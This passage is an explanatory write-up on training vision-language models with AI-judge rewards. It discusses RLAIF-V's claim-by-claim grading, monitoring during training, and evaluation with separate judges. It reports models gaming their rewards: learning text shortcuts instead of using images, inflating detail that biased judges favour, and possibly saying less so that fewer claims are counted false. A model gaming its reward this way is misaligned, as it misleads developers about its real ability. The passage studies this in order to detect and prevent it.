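In both the plot experiments and the medical study, a program, rather than a judge, set the reward by checking the answers. The results show that a model can earn reward through text without getting better at using images, but they don't show how much a biased judge increases hallucination. The effect could be larger with a judge, because a judge that prefers detail rewards the model for inventing it, whereas an answer check gives no reward for a wrong answer.

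### Rewarding claims one at a time

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one rewarded by a judge that uses the image and one by a judge that doesn't, and have people count the hallucinations in each copy's answers. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the closest comparison here, but it changed how a judge graded the answers, not whether the judge had the image.

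Their method checks each claim separately:

1. The model being trained answers each question several times. Both sides of every pair therefore have the same author and a similar style.
2. A language model splits each answer into factual claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. A VLM answers each yes/no question from the image.
4. The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely than "yes".
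5. The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one. Yu and colleagues drop some pairs so that the two sides differ by less than one word in average length.
6. They train the model on the pairs with DPO, then repeat the whole process with new answers.

The length matching matters because the score counts only false claims. An answer that makes no claims gets the best possible score, so without length matching, the model could learn to say as little as possible.

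Yu and colleagues compared this with asking the same VLM for one overall score per answer. The table gives the share of pairs where people agreed with the label and the share of image descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent object after training.

| Source of the labels | Human agreement | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5% |
| One overall score, 34B judge | 66.7% | 53.1% |
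| Claim by claim, 34B judge | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Claim by claim, 12B judge | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V's preferences | 92.3% | 37.9% |

The same judge model had the image in both cases, but training on its overall scores barely reduced hallucination, while training on its claim-by-claim scores reduced it by more than half. Even a much smaller judge's claim-by-claim scores worked better than the large judge's overall scores. This fits the idea that detail and fluency influence a judge less when it checks one plain statement at a time. But the prompt for the overall score listed several criteria, so the judge may have been rewarding other qualities. A lot of random error in the overall scores could also explain why they had so little effect.

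These are the best results here for any change to a judge's grades. On a test that counts common objects, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 54.5% to 10.5% after four rounds of training, though this test may overstate the improvement. People also checked 146 responses to a wider range of questions and found that the share with any hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. That is still a large improvement, and measuring it didn't depend on a model's grading.

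Another experiment supports drawing both answers from the same model. When Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with ones written by human annotators, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, although the human answers were more accurate. The model probably learned to imitate the annotators' style, a shortcut that also misled reward models trained on human and model captions.

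### What to monitor during training

A developer can't tell from the reward whether the model is using images. In the plot experiment, the reward reached 97% of its maximum by step 13, while accuracy on new plots kept improving until about step 75. Before training, the developer should set aside a few hundred questions with checked answers and some requests for descriptions, and run the model on all of them. They can then repeat the following measurements at regular intervals.

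Longer answers contain more hallucinations even if each claim is no more likely to be false. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with 4 claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 12 has a 46% chance. It helps to track answer length separately for each type of question, since a description can reasonably get longer while an answer that names a color shouldn't.

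One way to measure unsupported claims is to split a sample of answers into claims and check them against the images. This gives the number of false claims per answer, the share of claims that are false, and the number of true claims. If the share of false claims stays at 5% while answers triple in length, the model has become wordier but no less accurate per claim. If false and true claims both fall, the model may be producing fewer false claims only because it produces fewer claims overall, as appears to be the case for several of the models trained to hallucinate less.

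One test is to remove the image, compare accuracy with that on the correct image, and count how many answers change. If accuracy without the image rises faster than accuracy with it, as on PMC-VQA, that is a sign that the model is learning text patterns. A useful second test is to swap in another image, preferably one for which the correct answer is different.

Testing a model without images can fail to reveal that its gains came from text. In the geometry experiment, models trained on real diagrams and models trained on gray canvases both gained almost nothing when tested without diagrams. The gray-canvas models had learned something from text that helped only when a diagram was there to apply it to, so the same pattern in the other models doesn't prove that they learned from the diagrams. Training a second model with the images blanked and testing both on real images would show how much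 of the gain depends on seeing the images in training. This takes a lot of compute, but a short run on a smaller model may be enough to reveal a bad dataset before the main run.

It also helps to make one detail false in fresh answers from the model and regrade them. A judge that penalized false details before training may not penalize the kind the model has since learned to write. If the reward rises while false claims become more common, the developer should stop training and correct the judge. Increasing β slows the damage but does not fix the reward.

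### Why the same judge can't evaluate the result

Training pushes the model towards answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. In the mug example, training raised the judge's average score by 0.45 points, so an evaluation by the same judge would show a clear improvement, even though the share of true answers fell from 80% to 35%.

A different judge helps only if it has different biases, and most of the judges that Zou and colleagues tested favored informative answers. Researchers can also easily use the same judge for training and evaluation by accident. In the video study that took its rewards from captions, ChatGPT supplied the training scores and graded the benchmarks.

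The final evaluation should therefore include questions with short, verified answers that a program can grade, and a sample of longer answers that people check against the images without knowing which model wrote them. With 200 answers from each model and a hallucination rate near 40%, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 10-point difference between models is probably real, but a 3-point difference is not worth reporting as progress.
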